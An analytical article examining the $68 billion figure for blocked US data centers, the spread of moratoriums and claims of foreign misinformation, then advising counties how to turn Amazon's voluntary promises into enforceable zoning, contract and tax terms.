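Tom's Hardware linked the $68 billion to Amazon in a headline on 5 October, *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* (Uko, 2026). In his warning about the race, Garman cites the number of moratoriums but no dollar figure. Uko had already reported the $68 billion on 21 September, eleven days before Garman's post, in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). The October headline most likely combined that existing figure with Garman's warning. There is no good evidence that Amazon ever used the figure, so anyone who quotes it should credit the people who compiled it.

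Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The count covers all developers, not just Amazon. Two Tom's Hardware headlines left out "or delayed".

10a Labs funds the tracker (Exponent, 2025), and the tracker sells its reports, one of them for $2,500 (Data Center Watch, 2025). The tracker therefore has a commercial reason to make opposition look important. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but residents can't easily check a total when the list of projects behind it is for sale.

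### What the tracker counts

Data Center Watch's first major report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, is the best guide to the tracker's method because it is free and lists individual projects. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition, and as delayed if the schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The dollar figures are planned investments, sometimes estimates, rather than money anyone has lost.

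These definitions can make the damage look larger than it is. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the tracker still counts the first as blocked. The first report found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. One Arizona project, by the developer Tract, accounted for $14 billion of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later, after winning the mayor's support. Almost 80% of the "blocked" investment therefore had a new site by the end of the summer.

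A project could count as delayed even after it had won its main approval. Officials approved a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, in October 2024, but the report still listed it because opponents could fight the power lines it needed. A single project, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half of the delayed total. Data Center Watch warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since permits, power supply and the market all play a part.

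The method also misses some effects of opposition that are hard to count. If a developer hears that a county is hostile and never applies, no project appears on the tracker's list. These decisions will become more common as more places adopt moratoriums in advance.

The later totals have moved around a lot:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
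| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The number of projects in the first row comes from S&P Global. The total for all of 2025 was roughly $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), so the first three months of 2026 nearly matched the whole previous year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called this a structural shift "rather than a cyclical spike". The total fell 48% in the next quarter, to well below its level a year earlier.

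A single quarter's fall doesn't mean that opposition is fading, because two or three giant projects can move the total by tens of billions of dollars. TechSpot also reports that the tracker had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. But the $68 billion is poor evidence for a growing threat, because it was the lower of the two figures for 2026.

TechSpot also reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that the tracker began following that quarter. The group behind the tracker looks for opposition, so it may be more likely to notice a project once people start fighting it. The share of all new US projects that run into trouble could therefore be much lower.

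### How many moratoriums there are

Garman's figure of more than 100 covers moratoriums that governments are considering. Some will fail, and others will apply to places where nobody wants to build. In his post, he doesn't separate town moratoriums from state ones or say how many were already in force.

Statewide restrictions on data centers could do the most damage to the industry. Legislators in 14 states had proposed them by the end of March 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium.

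Most local moratoriums have an end date. The examples below are mainly from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Place | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Up to one year, from 14 July 2026 | Concern about electricity bills and the environment |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google's $2 billion proposal in a neighboring city |
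| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Developers had approached nearby communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

Harpersville had no data center proposal when it acted, so its moratorium stopped no known project. Independence County had no specific proposal either, but its ban lasts into the next decade and is likely to send developers elsewhere. Counting these two measures as equal is therefore of little use for judging the AI race.

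Texas could matter more than all the local examples combined. By early August, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections for data centers, along with an audit. Developers had announced 371 projects in Texas, and it's an obvious destination for companies that other states turn away. The order is also evidence that business-friendly places want to slow down too. But the pause doesn't necessarily ban construction, and a site with its own power plant might be able to go ahead.

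Seventeen ballot measures on data centers had also advanced in the 2026 election cycle by late September, on subjects from zoning to noise limits. Some would regulate data centers without banning them, so not all of them count as moratoriums.

### New York's moratorium

Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the state's legislature had already passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act on her own. She signed an executive order on 14 July. According to her press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire), the state would pause environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year while it wrote rules to protect electricity customers and the environment.

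Hochul also promised to seek the repeal of sales tax exemptions for massive data centers and to create a framework to help localities get more out of new projects. Amazon's Commitment covers the same subjects, but a state can put its requirements into law. New York had published new guidelines for data center development by late September, so officials were making use of the time.

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a rough idea of the losses from blocked projects. If all $10 billion of development is delayed a year and then goes ahead, the country loses a year's use of those buildings. If the developers abandon the projects, it loses more, unless they build in another state. Either outcome is expensive for New York, but neither would decide a race between the United States and China.

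A pause is most useful when a government has specific rules to write and enough staff to write them. A county that waits a year and does nothing will face the same application knowing no more about it. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in the Brookings article *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments need to hold the companies accountable. Their case for oversight instead of moratoriums is much better than "build quickly or lose to China", because it gives local officials a way to address the harm.

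### Do blocked projects disappear?

Many projects move, shrink or come back. The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it announced a building a third of the size on the same site, farther from homes. The change reduced capacity, but planning is supposed to produce changes like this.

In Saline Township, Michigan, the board and planning commission rejected a $16 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the town settled, and construction went ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Project Blue also continued after Tucson refused to annex its site.

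Local decisions do end some projects. Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its zoning rules, which stopped a $1.5 billion proposal. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board canceled it. The developers may have invested elsewhere, but neither project has a clear replacement.

US data center construction has kept growing. Spending on the buildings reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). This Census Bureau figure excludes servers, which often cost more than the building. Phillips (2026), in *Data center construction spending surged in July*, also found that the boom was strengthening even as the backlash grew.

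This is good evidence that opposition hasn't stopped the buildout so far. It is weaker evidence about the future, because crews are now building projects approved months or years ago. If moratoriums passed this summer reduce construction, the effect may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

Data center construction is already shifting to newer markets. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a report from the property firm JLL, says these markets accounted for 77% of the North American construction pipeline in the first half of 2026. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), which uses another property firm's figures, reports that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction. Companies move for cheaper land and available power as well as friendlier officials, so opposition explains only part of the shift, but both reports describe an industry that can relocate.

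### $68 billion compared with what companies plan to build

Planned spending on US data centers is still rising, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*. If all the projects due to start by the end of 2028 are worth roughly $2.5 trillion, the $68 billion is only 2.7% of the total. That comparison is unfair to Garman, though, because the $68 billion covers three months of opposition, while the total covers almost three years of construction.

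The period from April 2026 to December 2028 has eleven quarters. The result depends on what happens in the other ten and on whether a delay counts as a loss.

| Assumption | Value affected | Share of $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion once, and nothing afterward | $68 billion | 2.7% |
| $68 billion every quarter | $748 billion | 30% |
| $130 billion every quarter | $1,430 billion | 57% |
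| $68 billion every quarter, counting only blocked projects | About $210 billion | 8% |
| Same, but projects like Tract's count as moved | About $47 billion | 2% |

The last two rows use the proportions from the tracker's first report, in which 28% of the affected value was blocked, or about 6% without Tract's project. The mix may have changed since then. These rows are not forecasts, but they show that with the same $68 billion a quarter, the share at risk could be 30% or 2%, depending on how "blocked" is defined.

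The larger percentages have two other problems. A project that stays in court for a year could appear in several quarterly totals, so adding the totals together may count it more than once. And the $2.5 trillion surely includes proposals that would not have gone ahead anyway, because developers often consider several sites for one data center. If a county rejects one of three possible sites, the tracker could record a multibillion-dollar loss even though the company planned to build only one data center.

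Still, if opposition really removed 30% of planned construction, Garman would be right to call it a national problem. A reporter could test this by finding out what has since happened to each project the tracker listed as blocked or delayed in early 2026. That would be far more informative than next quarter's total.

### Chips, power and sites

How much a blocked data center reduces the country's computing power depends on what else is in short supply. If companies can't get enough chips, the loss may be very small, because the same chips will go into another building. But if they have more chips than their data centers have the space and power to run, every blocked site means less computing.

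Data center space with power is scarce. JLL found that only about 1% of North American data center capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026, even as companies took up a record 25 gigawatts. Vincent cites a CBRE vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main markets and reports that local approvals now limit growth, along with power and fiber connections. This is the best evidence for Garman's second and third steps, and it comes from firms whose clients are spending their own money on these decisions.

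But local opposition is only one cause of delays, and a project with county approval can still wait years for transformers. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers, with 16 gigawatts of demand, that developers planned to complete in 2026. It expected 30 to 50% of them to be delayed, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts showed no signs of construction. Sightline blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition.

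The comparison with China depends on the same question. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only part of the world's capacity, and companies have built much more since. Newer figures for individual sites are in Epoch AI's data on frontier data centers, which Globaia (2026) republished in September.

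Suppose, based on those shares, that the United States has 75 units of computing capacity and China has 15, and that both would triple their capacity over the next few years.

| Case | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Both triple | 225 | 45 | 5 to 1 |
| Both triple, but opposition stops 30% of new US capacity | 180 | 45 | 4 to 1 |
| China grows sixfold, with no US opposition | 225 | 90 | 2.5 to 1 |
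| China grows sixfold, and opposition stops 30% of new US capacity | 180 | 90 | 2 to 1 |

In this example, even severe opposition reduces the lead much less than faster growth in China does. China's growth depends heavily on chips, because US export controls have restricted its access to the most advanced ones since 2022. US decisions about chip exports could therefore affect the race more than local decisions to block data centers.

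China's advantage over the United States is in electricity. It generates more than twice as much and has been adding power plants much faster. If China gets enough good chips, it may have less trouble finding somewhere to run them. The American position in the race therefore depends on power plants and transmission lines as well as zoning votes.

### The best case for the warning, and the replies

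Garman's warning is most convincing if moratoriums spread. A developer that is blocked in one county can try the next, but Superior and Harpersville both acted because of proposals made to their neighbors. If every county near a good transmission line does the same, developers can no longer avoid moratoriums by moving. Sites with enough land and power for a large campus are rare, and a company that leaves one may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection.

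A 500-megawatt campus is only 2% of the capacity that North American companies took up in the first half of 2026, so any one county can refuse it without affecting the AI race. But if hundreds of counties refuse for the same reason, the country could end up with too little capacity. Rosen (2026) makes a broader version of this case in *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* and treats the dispute as part of a vital fight over AI.

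Because this argument supports every data center equally, it can't help a county judge whether a particular site would drain its wells or whether a tax abatement is too generous. Amazon's data centers also run many services other than AI, from banking to video streaming, so officials can't assume that a new one will strengthen national defense.

If the benefits are national and the burdens are local, it makes sense to pay host communities more and protect them better, as countries do for other facilities that everyone needs and few people want next door. Garman's argument is therefore a good reason for Amazon to offer stronger terms rather than for a county to accept weaker ones. A few extra months of negotiation would set Amazon back less than a refusal would.

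Some Amazon employees reject the AI race argument. Fortune reported that Liesl Wigand, a senior software engineer, told a hearing in Seattle, "Let's not let Big Tech burn Seattle to win the AI race." She said local governments should set the terms for construction.

### Foreign misinformation

Garman also wrote that there are "widespread reports" of various countries planting misinformation about data centers to trick Americans into slowing down. He didn't name the countries. *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'* (Woollacott, 2026) covered the claim three days later. Such reports do exist, but their evidence supports only the much smaller claim that some accounts linked to China have tried to influence the debate.

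The two best-documented cases come from technology companies that investigated accounts on their own services. In June, OpenAI banned a group of likely Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments probably ran them. In the same NPR story, as carried by Michigan Public, OpenAI's head of threat investigations, Ben Nimmo, said, "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded."

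In August, the social media platform X reported a suspected Chinese bot farm. Roughly 200 of its accounts were trying to turn Americans against AI, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), which also notes that opposition was already widespread. *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (Global Times, 2026) reports that X found about 200,000 accounts in the whole network, so only about one in a thousand posted on this subject. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in playing the story down, but data centers were probably not the main focus of a network that used so few of its accounts on them.

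The accounts posted that data centers raise household electricity prices and strain the grid. Calling this misinformation is awkward, because the independent monitor of the largest US grid has also found that data centers raise the cost of power. A foreign account can repeat a true or partly true statement for bad reasons, so residents should judge the statement by the evidence rather than by who posted it.

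Claims that China pays local protesters are even weaker. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that organizers were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also doubted the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

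Politicians and industry groups have pressed the issue anyway. In June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups had asked Congress to investigate. President Trump rejected the idea that China was behind the opposition that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). But in September he told Fox News that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing".

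PolitiFact reviewed the main reports that month and concluded that Trump and other Republicans had exaggerated China's role. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes its reasons. An April report said the Sierra Club was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money, but PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation. Another report came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, and its author acknowledged "organic opposition". Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, pointed out that Chinese state media mostly praises China's own AI. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations said that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success."

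Garman published his post nine days after PolitiFact's review and didn't mention it. He placed the claim about foreign misinformation directly before his count of moratoriums, which invites readers to connect the two. Governor Abbott of Texas has denied any such connection for his own order, telling Fox News, "I haven't done it because of anything said by China."

The evidence doesn't rule out some foreign influence. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the reports one by one and found them weak, but acknowledged that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American activist groups. Those groups have recently paid more attention to data centers and helped block them in one or two places, but this can't explain 843 groups in 49 states.

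An official who hears that a project's opponents are foreign agents should ask for evidence, as with any other accusation: a payment, a named recipient, and a link to something the group did. Without that evidence, the people at the meeting are probably residents with their own concerns, and their questions about water or noise still need answers.

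## Turning the promises into binding local terms

The Commitment alone gives residents nothing they can enforce. Courts generally enforce a promise if the other side gave something in return, or reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Amazon made its promises to the general public, asked no county to sign anything, and can change its web page at any time. A county that rezoned land because of Garman's post could argue that it had relied on him, but a judge would want to know exactly what he had promised that county.

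If the same promise appears in a zoning condition or a contract, the county can take the owner to court over it.

### Five binding instruments

| Instrument | Who signs | What it can require | Who can enforce it | What state law may forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning condition | The landowner agrees to it and the local board adopts it | Limits on noise, water and generators; road work | The local zoning office; in some states, neighbors who suffer harm | Conditions unrelated to the project's effects |
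| Development agreement | Landowner and local government | Larger payments and public works, in return for stable rules | Either party | The whole agreement, if no statute allows it; very long terms |
| Community benefits agreement | Developer and local groups, sometimes with the local government | Grants, local hiring, independent monitoring | Whoever signed | Officials trading a zoning vote for a payment |
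| Utility contract | Data center company and utility | Minimum payments, usage caps, reclaimed water | The utility, sometimes with its regulator | Electric rates that the regulator hasn't approved |
| Tax agreement | Company and county or development authority | Payments, jobs, repayment of tax breaks | The government that signed | Abatements longer or larger than the statute allows |

These are the usual rules, but they vary a lot between states, so the county attorney should check each one before negotiations start.

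The wording of proffers, the written conditions that a Virginia landowner offers when asking for a rezoning, matters a great deal. In PDCREF2 Chantilly LLC's *Proffered Conditions* (2023), a developer in Fairfax County agreed to conditions that also bind its successors, but only if the county granted the rezoning. In a Stafford County proffer statement from the law firm Hirschler, the new proffers replace all earlier ones on the property. A supervisor voting on an amendment like that should compare it line by line with the old version, because any earlier condition it leaves out will no longer apply.

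A county can ask for conditions only if it has a decision to make. Where the zoning code allows data centers "by right", a project that meets the written standards gets approval without negotiation. Counties that want to negotiate have to change their codes before an application arrives. The US Constitution also requires that the conditions a government imposes relate to a project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A county can make a data center pay for the road its trucks wear out, but probably not for a new high school.

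A development agreement can go further because the developer gets something in return, usually protection from later rule changes. In October 2026, King George County, Virginia, struck a $6 billion deal with Amazon. *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon* (Scott, 2026) quotes the county as recognizing that AWS has "vested rights" to redevelop a former coal plant and nearby industrial land. A vested right lets an owner build under the existing rules even if a later board tightens them.

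Amazon had good reason to want that protection in King George. The county approved the campus in 2023, but after the board's membership changed, it voted to renegotiate. Under county rules, only a supervisor who had voted for the deal could reopen it, and Cathy Binder said she had voted yes so that she could do so, Data Center Dynamics reported. A county that gives up the power to revisit its decisions should get a lot in return.

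Community benefits agreements let residents' groups sue on their own behalf. Without one, residents usually have to challenge the approval itself, which is slow. Town of Warrenton's *Amazon Vested Rights Determination* (2025) describes a suit that residents filed in March 2023 over an Amazon data center in the Virginia town. A judge let the suit go to trial almost a year later, and town staff approved the site plan anyway two months after that.

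Utility contracts suit promises about water, because the utility already reads the meters. Spotsylvania County's *PH95 Water and Wastewater Service Agreement* (2024), which covers an Amazon site in Virginia, has separate terms for drinking water, additional drinking water, reclaimed water and discharge. Electricity is harder for a county to control, because state regulators set most rates. A 2025 Missouri law protects households better than the Commitment does. It requires regulators to adopt rates under which large customers pay their share of costs, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*.

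### Get the figures before the vote

A board has the most leverage before it votes on a rezoning or tax break. By then it should have these figures in writing, with secrecy no excuse for withholding them:

- **Power:** the highest demand in megawatts, for each year until the campus is full.
- **Water:** use over a year and on the hottest day, by source, including water for purposes other than cooling.
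- **Noise:** the predicted level at the nearest homes at night, with all the cooling equipment running, and again with the generators on.
- **Generators:** their number, size and emission tier, the testing schedule, and the most hours a year that each may run.

The request for all water uses matters because an applicant asked only about cooling could leave out its other uses. In King George, Amazon applied to renew a permit for up to 6.4 million gallons of groundwater a year for employees, landscaping and other needs, none of it for cooling. A state report had just warned about the condition of the aquifer, and state senator Richard Stuart urged regulators to refuse the permit. Amazon then changed its plan, according to All Virginia News' *Amazon changes course on water use* (2026).

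In Stafford County, Virginia, the board raised a problem with the generators at Amazon's Potomac Church site after they had been approved in March 2025. *Amazon's $10M Road Cash Buys Dirty Generators Near Daycare* (Kiser, 2026) describes the debate in August. The generators meet Tier 2, an older and weaker standard than Tier 4. Virginia has generally required Tier 4 since July 2026, so Amazon's promise to use it at new sites adds little there.

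The county asked Amazon to consider upgrading the generators. Amazon's representative, Charlie Payne, replied that the upgraded equipment would weigh 12,000 to 15,000 pounds, more than the structure could support, and that replacing the generators would take two to four years. The supervisors voted 4 to 2 for an amendment that left the existing generators in place, across the street from a daycare. Engineers can design a building to carry heavier equipment, but only if the county asks early enough.

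Stafford residents also disputed a claim that the site would need evaporative cooling for only about 4% of operating hours, or 350 hours a year. One cited weather records showing temperatures above 85°F far more often than that. A part-time supervisor can't settle that argument at a hearing, but an engineer could by running several years of hourly weather data through the actual cooling design. The county should choose the engineer and have the applicant pay through a county account, so that the engineer works for the county.

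The same site shows why a county needs its own figure for the hottest day. Stafford's cap is 217,000 gallons of drinking water a day for two buildings, or 108,500 each. That is more than eight times the 13,000 gallons Garman gave for an average Amazon data center. Both numbers can be right, since the cap is a daily maximum and Garman's figure is an annual average.

In Montgomery County, Missouri, county commissioners joined Google and the governor to announce construction of Google's campus before the hearing on how much tax the company would pay, News From The States reported. This order was backward, because commissioners who have already celebrated a project will find it hard to threaten to reject it.

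### Choose the promises and add dates

Not every promise in the Commitment is worth a county's bargaining time. Training "up to" 100,000 workers across the country has no local meaning, and neither does a worldwide water goal. A county should concentrate on the site and put each promise where someone can enforce it:

| Amazon's promise | Local version | Best place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish energy and water use | Monthly figures for each building | Zoning condition or water contract |
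| Tier 4 generators at new sites | Tier 4 for every engine, including replacements | Zoning condition |
| No higher electricity bills | Full cost of service, a minimum payment and an exit fee | Utility contract, which the county can ask regulators to examine |
| No NDAs | Officials may disclose the site's power and water figures at any time | Development agreement |
| Return more water than it uses | A stated volume each year in the same watershed | Development agreement |
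| Local spending | Named amounts, recipients and due dates | Community benefits or grant agreement |

Amazon has promised more than $7 million for Montgomery County, including $3 million for emergency dispatch, over $1 million for a gathering space at the fairgrounds, and more than $3 million for community programs. Its announcement gives no payment date for any of these, so the company could pay the dispatch money as late as 2035 and still keep its promise.

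The promise "We're making a $3 million contribution" could easily be rewritten as "Amazon will pay $3 million into the county's dispatch fund by 1 March 2027, whether or not construction has started." The final clause matters because a benefit tied to construction disappears if the company changes its plans.

Deadlines tied to construction milestones can slip. Under Stafford's conditions, Amazon can keep using drinking water at peak times for up to two years after the second building gets its occupancy certificate, which allows people to start using it. The certificate is targeted for July 2028, so the peak use would end by July 2030. If the certificate comes two years late, the deadline moves to 2032. Adding "and in any case no later than 31 December 2030" would prevent this.

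### Writing the water clause

"We will report water use" doesn't specify a site, a deadline, a recipient or a penalty. A county could turn it into something like this, with numbers that suit its own water system:

> The owner must meter all water entering and leaving each building. By the tenth day of each month, the owner must send the county the previous month's total from each water source, the volume discharged, and the amount used on the busiest day. The first report is due one month after the first building opens. The county may publish the figures and test the meters. If a report is more than ten days late, the owner will pay $5,000 for each further day. If it is 60 days late, the county will issue no new occupancy certificates for the site until it receives the report. If the site uses more than 200,000 gallons in a day, the owner will pay $500 for every 1,000 gallons above that limit.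 These duties apply to anyone who later owns, leases or operates the site.

The right to publish is essential because without it, the county could have the figures and still face a claim that they are trade secrets. The right to test the meters means residents don't have to take Amazon's word or wait for an annual audit of worldwide totals.

The late fee is about $1.8 million over a full year, or only 0.02% of the cost of a $10 billion campus. A much larger fee could fail in court, because judges often refuse to enforce a contract payment that punishes one side instead of compensating the other. The county should therefore record how it chose the amount, including costs such as sending its own engineer to read the meters.

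Withholding occupancy certificates is the stronger penalty, because a finished building full of idle computers costs far more than $5,000 a day. But state law has to allow it, and the county must be willing to use it.

The clause limits water use as well as requiring reports, because a company could report accurately every month and still drain the town's reserve. At the rate above, going 50,000 gallons over the limit would cost $25,000 a day. If the water system could run short, the contract should also let the utility reduce the supply.

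### Secure the money against a sale or cancellation

A promise is hard to enforce if the company that made it has sold the land or has no assets. Developers often sign through a subsidiary created for a single project, and one developer may win the rezoning and then sell to another. Conditions attached to the land usually bind the buyer, as in the Fairfax proffers, but a private contract may not unless it is written to do so. The agreement should keep the seller responsible until the buyer has accepted every duty in writing. If Amazon signs through a subsidiary, the county should ask for a guarantee from the parent company.

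A county can also lose money if the developer cancels the project. Suppose the county spends $12 million on a road for a campus, and the developer agrees to repay it at $2 million a year for six years. If the developer cancels after three payments, the county is $6 million short. A letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on demand, could cover the unpaid balance and shrink as payments arrive. A bond is similar, but an insurer usually pays after the county shows that the developer has failed to meet its obligations.

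Stafford has made some progress on this. Payne told supervisors that a $160 million bond and performance agreement for the water reuse system was already underway. That is more than 20 times the total community contributions Amazon has promised Montgomery County. Residents should still ask for the signed bond, because its wording determines when the county can collect.

Stafford's staff estimated that the site required about $3 million of road work, and Amazon offered the county $10 million instead of doing the work itself. That looks like a good trade even if the work costs twice the estimate, although the county now has to buy the land and manage construction. Supervisor Tinesha Allen wanted to prioritize a damaged section of Old Potomac Church Road, but the county can also spend the money on other transportation needs in the area. People who live on that road should get the board to commit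 to the repair before it spends the money.

### Loudoun County

Opponents in Loudoun County, Virginia, have won the most so far, though part of their victory still depends on a vote. *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition* (JoJack, 2026) reports that Amazon had bought George Washington University's Ashburn campus and was seeking by-right approval for four data center buildings. The county supervisors might therefore have had little legal power to refuse. *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026) reports that residents and officials wanted to avoid a long court battle.

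On 20 October the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, announced a deal in which Amazon would withdraw the application and give up any legal action to build data centers there. According to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026), Amazon will also donate 25 acres for an arts center and an indoor sports facility, contribute $5 million to the county's housing fund, and seek to rezone the remaining land to bar data centers, even by special exception.

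Most of the total of about $70 million is the 25 acres of land, which the county values at $65 million. Amazon paid $427 million for 122 acres, or about $3.5 million an acre, so the 25 acres cost it roughly $88 million. The county's lower value may reflect what the land is worth without data centers.

The county is giving up tax revenue in return. *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026) reports that Loudoun's data centers paid about $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026 on 56.5 million square feet. At around $21 a square foot, 800,000 square feet might have brought in $17 million a year. On that estimate, the lost tax would exceed Amazon's $70 million in a little over four years. Homes and shops on the site will also pay tax, but the residents will need schools and other services. Giving up this revenue for housing is still a reasonable choice because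 Loudoun already depends heavily on data centers.

Randall expects the rezoning to take about a year. Once the board adopts it, the ban will be part of the zoning law and will bind any buyer. Until then, residents depend on whatever Amazon has signed. They should ask the county for the agreement and look in the land records for a deed to the 25 acres. A recorded covenant, which is a restriction attached to the title, would keep data centers off the site even if the rezoning stalled or Amazon sold.

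Amazon's vice president for data center delivery, Joshua Weissman, also told Hong that Loudoun would be "a focus" for Built Together. That part is voluntary and has no amount attached.

### Calvert County

Opponents in Calvert County, Maryland, stopped an Amazon project without getting any binding promise from the company. AWS applied in May 2026 to build near the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant. Voters strongly opposed large data centers in the 23 June primary election, according to WTOP News' *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Md.’s Calvert Cliffs* (2026). WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) reported that observers credited the issue with unseating local politicians in some Maryland counties.

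AWS withdrew its application on 4 August and said it wouldn't pursue the project, according to a county statement in 977 The Bay's *AWS Withdraws Proposed Calvert County Data Center Project* (2026). A withdrawal doesn't stop a company from applying again. Two weeks after AWS withdrew, the county commissioners voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on accepting or approving site plans for data centers. 977 The Bay's *Calvert County Commissioners Enact Six-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that it took effect on 28 August. It will therefore expire at the end of February 2027 unless the commissioners extend it.

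The moratorium binds every developer, but only for six months. The commissioners plan to discuss whether the zoning ordinance should keep data centers as a permitted use. If they don't change it by March, opponents may face a new application with no more legal protection than they had in May. Unlike Loudoun, the county received no land or money, but it didn't have to promise Amazon anything.

### Northwest Louisiana

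Amazon's largest local offer is up to $400 million for water infrastructure in northwest Louisiana. Like the training target, the offer has no minimum, so residents can rely only on the money that a public water system has secured in a signed contract. That contract should list each plant and pipeline, with its completion date and owner. It should also specify who pays for cost overruns and who maintains the infrastructure afterward.

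The offer is more than 50 times the size of Amazon's contribution in Montgomery County, but part of the work may serve only the data center, as with Meta's spending on pipes. If Amazon's site used 80% of a new $100 million plant, the benefit to everyone else would be closer to $20 million.

### Montgomery County, Missouri

Montgomery County has a binding tax agreement with Amazon and a list of gifts that mostly look voluntary. Missouri's Chapter 100 bonds let a county take formal ownership of a company's equipment and lease it back. The equipment is then exempt from property tax, and the company makes agreed payments instead. Amazon's lease runs for 25 years, according to ArcaMax, and the county can go to court if Amazon doesn't pay.

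The $7 million in contributions comes to between 0.7 and 2.9 cents for every dollar of equipment tax the county forgoes, depending on how much Amazon builds. Site Selection reports that Amazon also plans community payments of $1.5 million a year in 2026 and 2027. The total, $3 million, is the same as the promised dispatch money, so the county should say whether these payments are the dispatch money or an addition to it.

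Amazon has also said it will build a bridge over a railroad and donate a new water system to the local water district. Both could outlast the tax deal. Because the district will have to pay for repairs to the water system, it should get the terms of the donation in writing, including tests of the system before the district takes it over.

The commissioners had a chance to settle all this before they gave final approval. Their vote in December 2025 covered only the framework and the cost-benefit analysis and didn't authorize construction, according to KBIA's *Montgomery County Commission approves Amazon data center tax incentive framework* (2025). They later approved the tax breaks unanimously, according to Ground News' *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Amazon data center*. Between the two votes, they could have made a payment schedule a condition of final approval.

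Opponents haven't stopped the campus, but a lawsuit that Preserve Montgomery County filed in February 2026 is still in court. In September, a judge dismissed the state as a defendant (Shiner, *Judge dismisses state from Montgomery County data center lawsuit*, 2026) but let the group continue its challenge (KBIA, *Advocacy group can continue to challenge data centers being built*, 2026).

The county now has another chance to negotiate. *Amazon plans to expand Montgomery County data center sites* (Houston, 2026) reports that on 22 October an Amazon representative told the commissioners the company wants up to 15 more buildings on as much as 890 acres at a separate site. That would nearly double the 17 buildings already planned. If Amazon wants a tax break for the new site, the commissioners can refuse to vote on it until the company has set dates for the first $7 million and agreed to monthly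 water reports from both campuses.
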